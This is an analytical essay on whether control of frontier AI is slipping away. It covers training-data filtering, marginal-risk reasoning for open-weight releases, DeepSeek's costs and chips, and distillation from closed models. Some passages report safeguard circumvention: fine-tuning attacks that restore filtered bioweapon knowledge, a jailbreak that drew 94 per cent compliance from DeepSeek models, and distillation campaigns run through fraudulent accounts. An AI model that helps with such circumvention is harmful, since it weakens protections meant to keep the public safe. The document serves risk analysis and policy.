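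Filtering the training data has worked better than adding defences after training. If a model has never read about a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject instead of recovering hidden knowledge. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using automatic filters to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then trained the models further on such text, as an attacker would. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier defences had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Bengio and colleagues summarise the advantage over defences added after training as tenfold.

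A defence ten times better than a weak one may not be enough. By the 6ND rule, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nine hours on one H100 chip. A serious attacker could use far more computing power, but would also have to collect good text on the subject, and 300 million tokens is about as much as 2,000 books contain.

Filtering also has a weakness that more filtering won't fix. The researchers found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool. The risk then depends largely on what information is available to supply, and on whether the user could have managed without the model's help.

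Tse and colleagues point out that no one yet knows reliably which texts give a model which abilities. Leaving texts out of the training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful assistant, but a model that can't read code closely enough to find its flaws isn't much good at programming.

Tse and colleagues report that filtering causes no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may impair beneficial abilities. Both can be right, because some beneficial work, such as vaccine research, is related to the material the filter removes.

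Some newer ideas would build the protection into the model's structure. Researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules that the developer can withhold at release, but only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of frontier models.

Even a perfect training-data filter would protect only the models whose developers used it. Nobody can filter the training data of a model that is already public, and one unfiltered model of equal ability would give an attacker what the filtered ones lack. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. They therefore want developers to judge a release by what a capable attacker could get out of it.

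### The extra harm from one more release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned it for misuse and compared the result with other models. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI accepted that publication might add to the biological risk, but concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

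OpenAI's conclusion concerned marginal risk, the extra harm that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk of a release = risk with the release − risk without it

The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If an equally capable model is already public, keeping a second one secret protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. In their paper setting out the benefits of open release, Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. This test guards against the common mistake of blaming a new model for dangers that a search engine already poses.

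The extra harm from publishing an open-weight model depends on what people could use without it. A closed model is a poor baseline, even if it scores the same on a test, because its host can refuse requests and ban users. The 1.2-point difference between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model is therefore weak evidence about the extra harm from publishing gpt-oss. Its similar score to other open-weight models is better evidence, provided those models are as easy to get and run.

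The baseline also changes each time a model is released or leaked, because that model is then part of what the next one is compared with. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison "a moving target" and note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Because LLaMA had leaked in March 2023, Llama 2 added less to the public's abilities that July than it otherwise would have. The leak would have helped Meta defend its decision to release Llama 2 on grounds of marginal risk, if it had wanted to.

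Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 5 per cent. Fifteen developers each publish a model that just passes. After the last release, the risk is 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1 times the original, although no single release looked dangerous to the regulator. Real releases won't all raise the risk by the full 5 per cent, and some will lower it by helping defenders. But the test itself doesn't stop the total risk from growing, as Bengio and colleagues also warn.

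Tse and colleagues have a partial answer. They would suspend a release that crosses fixed red lines, whatever other models can do, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But they also propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which reintroduces the moving baseline. As the frontier advances, a model with a given dangerous ability will eventually fall far enough below it to qualify for the lighter checks, even though the ability will be just as dangerous as before.

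The regulator could instead compare every release with the tools available on one fixed date, which would show her the whole increase in risk. But she would then have to decide how much total risk the public should bear, and the marginal test is appealing partly because nobody using it has to make that decision.

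## What DeepSeek's releases showed about cost

The claim that control is lost depends on strong models being cheap to make, because lower costs increase the number of developers who might publish one. The best-known evidence that they are cheap came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded and financed from his quantitative hedge fund. In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a general-purpose language model, and reported that training it cost less than $6 million. In January 2025 it published R1, which it made by training V3's base model to reason through a problem before answering.

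*Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists an update of V3 in March 2025 and a model for formal mathematical proofs in May, both with V3's architecture. DeepSeek also updated R1 that May, released V3.1 and V3.2 later in the year, and published a preview of V4 in April 2026.

### Why R1 looked like proof

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, which showed users only its final answers. Four months later R1 gave similar results, displayed its full reasoning, and was free to download. OpenAI's secrecy had apparently delayed competitors very little. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had also caught up despite the restrictions the United States had placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

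Investors were alarmed, and on 27 January the Nasdaq fell by more than 3 per cent and Nvidia's shares by about 17 per cent. Amodei called Nvidia's fall baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as quoted in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025).

Brookings argued that the chip export controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips have to learn to use them well. It added that there was a robust black market in controlled chips and that companies can rent computing power abroad. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that ideas can't be export-controlled. He was right, and DeepSeek had published many of its ideas. But a developer still needs chips to turn an idea into a model, so the strength of the case against chip controls depends on how many chips DeepSeek used.

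### What $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
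| Extending V3 to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training of V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total for V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| Training R1 from V3's base model | about 147,000 | $0.294 million |

(The last row comes from the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The hours there follow from the same $2 price.)

The hours are believable for the model DeepSeek described. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of an H100's usual peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported the hours honestly, because,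 as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

Even if every number is accurate, $5.6 million is the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", which are trials that show what each part of a design contributes. The figure also excludes any failed attempts before the final run and the salaries of the people who ran the trials. It evidently leaves out the cost of building an R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used in V3's post-training, since 5,000 chip-hours could hardly have covered it. If DeepSeek also learned from the answers of American models, as its rivals have alleged, those rivals paid for part of V3's development.

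The rental price covers two months' use of the cluster but not its purchase. Amodei cited a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and he put their cost at about $1 billion. At that price, $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million. The reported 50,000 chips could have supplied the chip-hours in V3's bill in 56 hours. DeepSeek presumably spent much of the rest of its computing time on research and serving users.

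The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates of V3's full cost that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The full cost of creating V3 includes the research behind it. A rival that already had the design, software, data and trained staff could repeat the training run for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's detailed paper brought other developers closer to having what they would need, but it didn't give them the training text.

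### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3 needed less computation mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design. Its router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the network uses only about an eighteenth of its parameters at a time. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, published five months earlier, on about as much text. That model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so training it took 11 times as much compute as training V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 still performed better than every other open-weight model.

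The design has a drawback, because the experts sit on different chips that must constantly send each other data, and the H800's connections are slow. DeepSeek wrote software that sends the data while the chips are calculating. The Brookings argument is most convincing here, because the export rules caused the slow connections and the engineers found a way around them. They may have had Nvidia's help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote that the company's technical support had helped DeepSeek use its H800s well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

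DeepSeek also used low-precision arithmetic, doing much of the work for V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit ones commonly used in training. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to move, and the chip can multiply such numbers about twice as fast. But it has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept higher precision for the sensitive steps, and claimed to be the first to show that the method works on an extremely large model.

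Low precision makes each operation faster but doesn't change the FLOP count. Since V3's chips ran at an ordinary speed overall, DeepSeek's engineering effort probably went mainly into maintaining that speed despite an awkward model design and restricted chips.

### Why R1 was so cheap to add

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1's own training cost $294,000. That is about a twentieth of what V3's training cost. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News. At $2 per chip per hour, $294,000 would pay for 12 days on that many chips.

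The method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes how it first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct result, such as the right number in a mathematics problem or code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to this score:

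score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, and the 4 correct ones earn 1 each while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Nobody has to write a worked solution or judge the reasoning. Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

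If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time. If a model solves a problem in 15.6 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 93 per cent. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is under 2 per cent. R1 was cheap because V3 could already produce some correct answers.

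R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then about 800,000 further training examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. V3 helped to produce and check some of these examples. (DeepSeek also used R1's output to train several smaller models.)

### Whether V3 broke the trend

Amodei had said in January, eight months before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, that R1 was probably very cheap to make from V3. He considered V3 the real achievement and praised its engineering, but denied that it changed the economics of AI.

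His argument compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the previous year that he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models, by a margin he equated with another twofold difference in cost. A model of V3's quality that simply followed the trend should then have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits what he said Sonnet cost. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at roughly the expected cost.

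The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei mentioned that in 2020 his team had estimated an improvement of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, the ordinary saving would be a factor of 3.4, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. He had reasons to prefer the higher rate, since the old estimate left out better hardware, and progress had probably sped up. But he also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier. Anthropic hadn't published Sonnet's exact cost.

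His most important point doesn't depend on the exact trend. The popular comparison was between the cost of one Chinese training run and the billions that American companies spend on everything, including research, staff and data centres. The difference in cost between a single Chinese run and a single American one was perhaps tenfold or less.

If V3 was on trend, that is only partly reassuring. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, a model that costs $45 million today would cost under $3 million in two years, whether or not any one company is exceptional. Amodei replied that companies put their savings into training better models, so the cost of the frontier keeps rising. That is a good answer to concerns about who leads, but any particular dangerous ability would still become affordable to more developers every year.

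### Chips as the bottleneck

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in a July 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. This seems to contradict the view that DeepSeek made chip controls pointless. Liang may have had commercial or patriotic reasons to complain, but as the founder he probably knew what was holding his company back.

Amodei used DeepSeek's success to defend the export controls. He argued that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, so its ability to train a strong model was no surprise, and that the controls were never meant to stop a purchase of that size. He said someone could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion. This fits what is known about the training of V3 and R1. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before the US government banned their sale to China,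 so the two models are weak evidence of what a developer could do without American chips.

DeepSeek later tried to use fewer Nvidia chips. According to press reports in August 2025, it tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. Training demands more of the hardware because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without a serious fault. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips, and a failure interrupts only some answers.

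DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. With V3's chips and efficiency, pre-training would take nearly 8 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million. Post-training also became more elaborate. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The pre-training cost is therefore probably a poorer guide to V4's total cost than it was to V3's.

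Accounts conflict over which chips trained V4. Two months before the release, an unnamed senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, possibly in breach of US export controls (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's chips. Both could be partly true, since a company can use different chips for different models or stages. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei said its processors had played a role, but the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown.

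If the official was right, American chips got past the controls, but DeepSeek still thought they were worth the legal risk. If Huawei's chips did most of the training, China has a supply of chips that the US government can't cut off, at least for models of this size. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't settle which is true. It reports that DeepSeek tested one piece of software for coordinating the model's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it gives speeds for inference and for generating answers during reinforcement learning. Neither result shows that Huawei's chips did the main pre-training.

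There is better evidence that V4 can run on Chinese chips. Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to V4 by the day of its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Controls on Nvidia's chips can slow DeepSeek's training of its next model without preventing Chinese companies from running the current one.

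### Cheap to train, cheap to use

Chinese models were not always cheaper to use, although many people took R1 as proof that they were. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared R1, its May update and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average. It also found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, with the widest gap in software engineering and hacking.

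The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety work, or done that work less well. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so this difference matters more to a business whose customers might misuse its chatbot than to an attacker who has the weights.

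NIST presented these results as a national victory and quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read the announcement carefully, but CAISI later published a result less flattering to American companies. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which NIST released in May 2026, compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more, so by then DeepSeek was selling this level of ability cheaply.

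DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the frontier by CAISI's estimate, and three to six months behind by DeepSeek's own. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. On CAISI's combined scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

### Who could do the same

Not just anyone could have trained V3 cheaply. Its final run used 2,048 chips for nearly two months, and DeepSeek had prepared for it for years. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu said the company had probably run its own data centre since 2019 and could rely on the hedge fund without needing to make a profit. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said it had about 150 engineers. Xu warned against drawing a general lesson from such an unusual company.

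Still, many organisations have tens of millions of dollars and can hire capable engineers. Jeremy Howard's 2023 estimate that a company or government could train its own model for about $100 million looks reasonable for a model like V3, and may be too high for a developer that starts from DeepSeek's published methods. Other Chinese companies did reach this level. By 2026 DeepSeek itself ranked V4's ability to use tools to carry out tasks as only on a par with that of the leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Amodei had predicted that growing spending would quickly end the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models. More than a year later, several companies were still making them, though their models trailed the best closed ones.

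"Cheaply" is most accurate for reasoning training. A university or a medium-sized company could afford the $294,000, and it could start from V3's weights, which DeepSeek had published. It would need skilled people and a couple of weeks on a few hundred good chips, which it could rent. Without V3 or another strong base model, it would first have to pay for pre-training, and $294,000 would cover less than three days of that on DeepSeek's cluster.

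## How much of a frontier model distillation can copy

R1 was cheap to train because DeepSeek already had V3. A developer can save still more by training on the answers of another company's model. If a model trained cheaply this way could become as good as any model it learned from, the claim that control is lost would be hard to rebut, because any company selling access to a frontier model would also be selling the means to copy it.

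### How a student learns from a teacher

The student's developer chooses prompts, such as several thousand programming problems, and sends them to the teacher. She collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, and discards any that are wrong or badly written. Then she trains the student on the remaining text in the usual way, by having it predict each token. Finally, she tests the student on new questions and compares its results with the teacher's and with its own from before the training.

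This method uses only the text that the teacher wrote, but the teacher computes more than that. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all these probabilities. Suppose a text begins "At dusk the sky turned", and the teacher gives "red" a probability of 50 per cent, "orange" 30, "dark" 15 and everything else 5. Training then reduces this quantity, summed over the vocabulary:

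loss = − Σ (teacher's probability of a token) × log(student's probability of that token)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A developer who has only the text sees the word "red", and the loss becomes −log(student's probability of "red"). That example doesn't show that "orange" was also a good choice. The student can still learn this from many samples, so training on text works but needs more data. For example, estimating the 15 per cent for "dark" with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,300 continuations of this one sentence.

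Some researchers reserve the word "distillation" for matching probabilities and call the text-only method imitation. Most people now use "distillation" for both.

The owner of a closed teacher model can hide its probabilities, design and training data. The owner can also hide its reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, but has to show paying customers the final answers. Releasing a teacher's weights also exposes its probabilities and reasoning, so anyone with enough hardware can use an open-weight model such as R1 as a teacher in the original sense.

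### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In March 2023, ten days after LLaMA leaked, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford published *Alpaca* (2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the outputs of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used text-davinci-003 to expand the set to 52,000 for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89.

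The five student authors were the judges, and the test was largely tasks like writing emails and social media posts. The researchers admitted that the test might be too narrow. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher, and that it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital instead of Dodoma.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much ability such students gain. They wanted to check the growing belief, spread partly by Sernau's memo at Google, that closed models would soon have no advantage. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as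 equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with known answers gave a different result. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly before imitation training and 15 per cent after training on the general conversations, while ChatGPT answered 31 per cent correctly. The student models didn't improve at coding or general knowledge either, and training them on more conversations didn't help.

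The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA did so 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained student 81 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. Alpaca's judges probably faced the same problem, which makes its 90 wins look less impressive.

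A narrow skill is much easier to copy than everything a model can do. In the same study, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling the test, then trained the same LLaMA model on them. Its score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. They thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied collection of answers, closer in size to the data used for pre-training. Starting from a larger base model improved their results more than collecting more conversations did.

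### Why reasoning copies better

The study's conclusion looks too pessimistic for the reasoning models that came later. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on the same roughly 800,000 examples as R1. The students below started from versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the same 32-billion-parameter base.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
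|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student distilled from R1 did far better on the mathematics competition than the same base model did after more than 10,000 rounds of trial and error. The student could learn the good problem-solving methods R1 had already found instead of having to discover them. For a developer with little computing power, copying a good teacher was clearly the better choice.

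These students succeeded where the ChatGPT imitators had failed partly because each training example showed the steps as well as the answer. They also started from better base models, and mathematics is a fairly narrow skill. Distillation still copied knowledge less well. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but scored only 34 per cent on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

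In early 2025, a group led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford trained a model called s1. They chose just 1,000 questions, collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on them in 26 minutes with 16 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $14. The model's score on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME rose from 8 to 17, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

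A thousand examples can teach a model to use what it has already learned, for instance by checking a result before giving it, but they can't teach it mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as training a model to extract knowledge it gained in pre-training. They also warn that a student model trained on answers beyond its knowledge may learn to guess.

Each of these cheap student models therefore started from a base model that was expensive to train. Pre-training the LLaMA model that Alpaca was built on took 4.2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The eight chips that turned it into Alpaca in three hours would have needed about 16 months to pre-train it, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3. That much compute would cost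 nearly $5 million at $2 per H100 hour. The s1 team paid nothing for the model because Alibaba had published the weights.

Distillation also lets outsiders upgrade a public model after its release. A company can download a strong base model and train it on answers from a closed model that didn't exist when the base came out. But the base still limits what the student can learn.

### How much of the gap it closes

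Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computing power could use distillation to keep up. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. The essay's weak guess is that distillation makes a developer's compute several times more effective, but not ten times.

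The models distilled from R1 are evidence that distillation greatly reduces the compute a developer needs, but the size of the reduction depends on the test. Without distillation, a developer would need orders of magnitude more pre-training compute to match a distilled model on MATH, but only several times as much on GPQA. Epoch AI therefore looks for evidence from broader sets of tests. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so the sixfold reduction can't all be attributed to distillation.

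OpenAI's "mini" models are smaller versions of its main ones, presumably distilled with full access to the teacher. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. That near-even split probably overstates how closely the smaller model matches the larger one, because voters judge style as well as substance, and mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

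Distillation can greatly shorten a follower's lag even if it never closes the gap. Suppose it makes the follower's compute four times as effective, so that a tenfold gap in compute becomes a 2.5-fold gap. If algorithms and hardware also cut the cost of a given ability fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a follower with a fixed budget would reach today's frontier in about 8 months instead of 20. The actual lag is shorter still, averaging about four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

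Distillation doesn't take much text either. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026), so 4 billion would cost $200,000, which many companies could afford. Anthropic tries to keep Chinese developers from buying the answers by refusing to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

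Frontier companies also use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. American developers sometimes use Chinese models as teachers, too. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model in 2026.

### Anthropic's accusations

The largest published counts of distillation come from Anthropic, which sells the models it accuses others of copying. Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is a request and Claude's response.

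| When Anthropic reported it | Accused company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
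| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The February figures total more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figure comes from a letter to American lawmakers and shouldn't be added to Alibaba's total from September, because the two periods overlap.

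Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which contains the September figures, describes several uses of these exchanges. Alibaba allegedly collected Claude's written reasoning to train its Qwen models and used Claude to help build its training software. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly sent Claude nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days, presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training. If this is true, Moonshot exposed its customers' secrets to an American competitor. Anthropic says it could see surveillance footage that one user had meant for Kimi.

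The counts therefore don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. But Alibaba's total is so large that this hardly matters in its case. Even if only one exchange in ten gave it a usable example of 1,000 tokens, it would have had 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil R1.

Anthropic has several reasons to make the problem look serious. It competes with these companies and is preparing to go public, as NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* points out. It also campaigns for export controls on chips, and the February post used distillation to defend them. The post argued that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because it depends partly on copying, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable. The second is true of the large models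 the accused companies build, but s1 shows that a small student model needs very few advanced chips.

Anthropic's broad claim that large-scale distillation took place is probably true. Outsiders can't check the internet addresses, payment details and account records behind it, but a company with this much at stake would take a considerable risk by inventing such detailed claims about named competitors. It is much less certain how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

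Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, according to NDTV Profit. China's Commerce Ministry gave the firmest denial, saying there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an earlier ministry statement also rejected the charge but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry can consistently hold both positions if it distinguishes ordinary distillation from theft, though the law on that distinction is unsettled.

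### Did Kimi K3 copy Claude?

The ministry was responding to a dispute over Kimi K3. Soon after Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had made it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He cited US government information and said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports that users had seen K3 call itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.

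This is good evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude. But the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a developer could collect some of it unintentionally. Even if the copying was deliberate, that wouldn't show how much of K3's ability came from it. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers said the distillation claims lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

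Anthropic's September report supports only part of what Kratsios said. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation, but describes the campaigns as aimed at Claude Opus, a less capable model than Fable. The only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes there was by Z.AI.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right on both counts, Moonshot still needed advanced chips despite copying Claude. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and a developer can't train a base model of that size from a few billion tokens of another model's answers.

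### What a provider can block

The argument that no one can stop distillation rests on the market that supplies it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market in China where intermediaries sell access to American models to students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as to AI companies. The intermediaries open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a provider demands an in-person check, agents recruit people in poor countries to pass it. Access can sell for 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, partly because the sellers also sell logs of the conversations to AI developers.

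A developer could therefore buy Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Uren thinks the American government would have to ban access almost entirely to disrupt this market, which would also cut off honest customers. He considers penalties for particular companies more promising, but expects the government to avoid them for fear of upsetting relations with Beijing.

He is persuasive about access. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. But a provider can also make its answers less useful for copying. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which leaves a student model fewer steps to learn from. Anthropic sends the full reasoning in encrypted form and has added defences against attempts to recover it.

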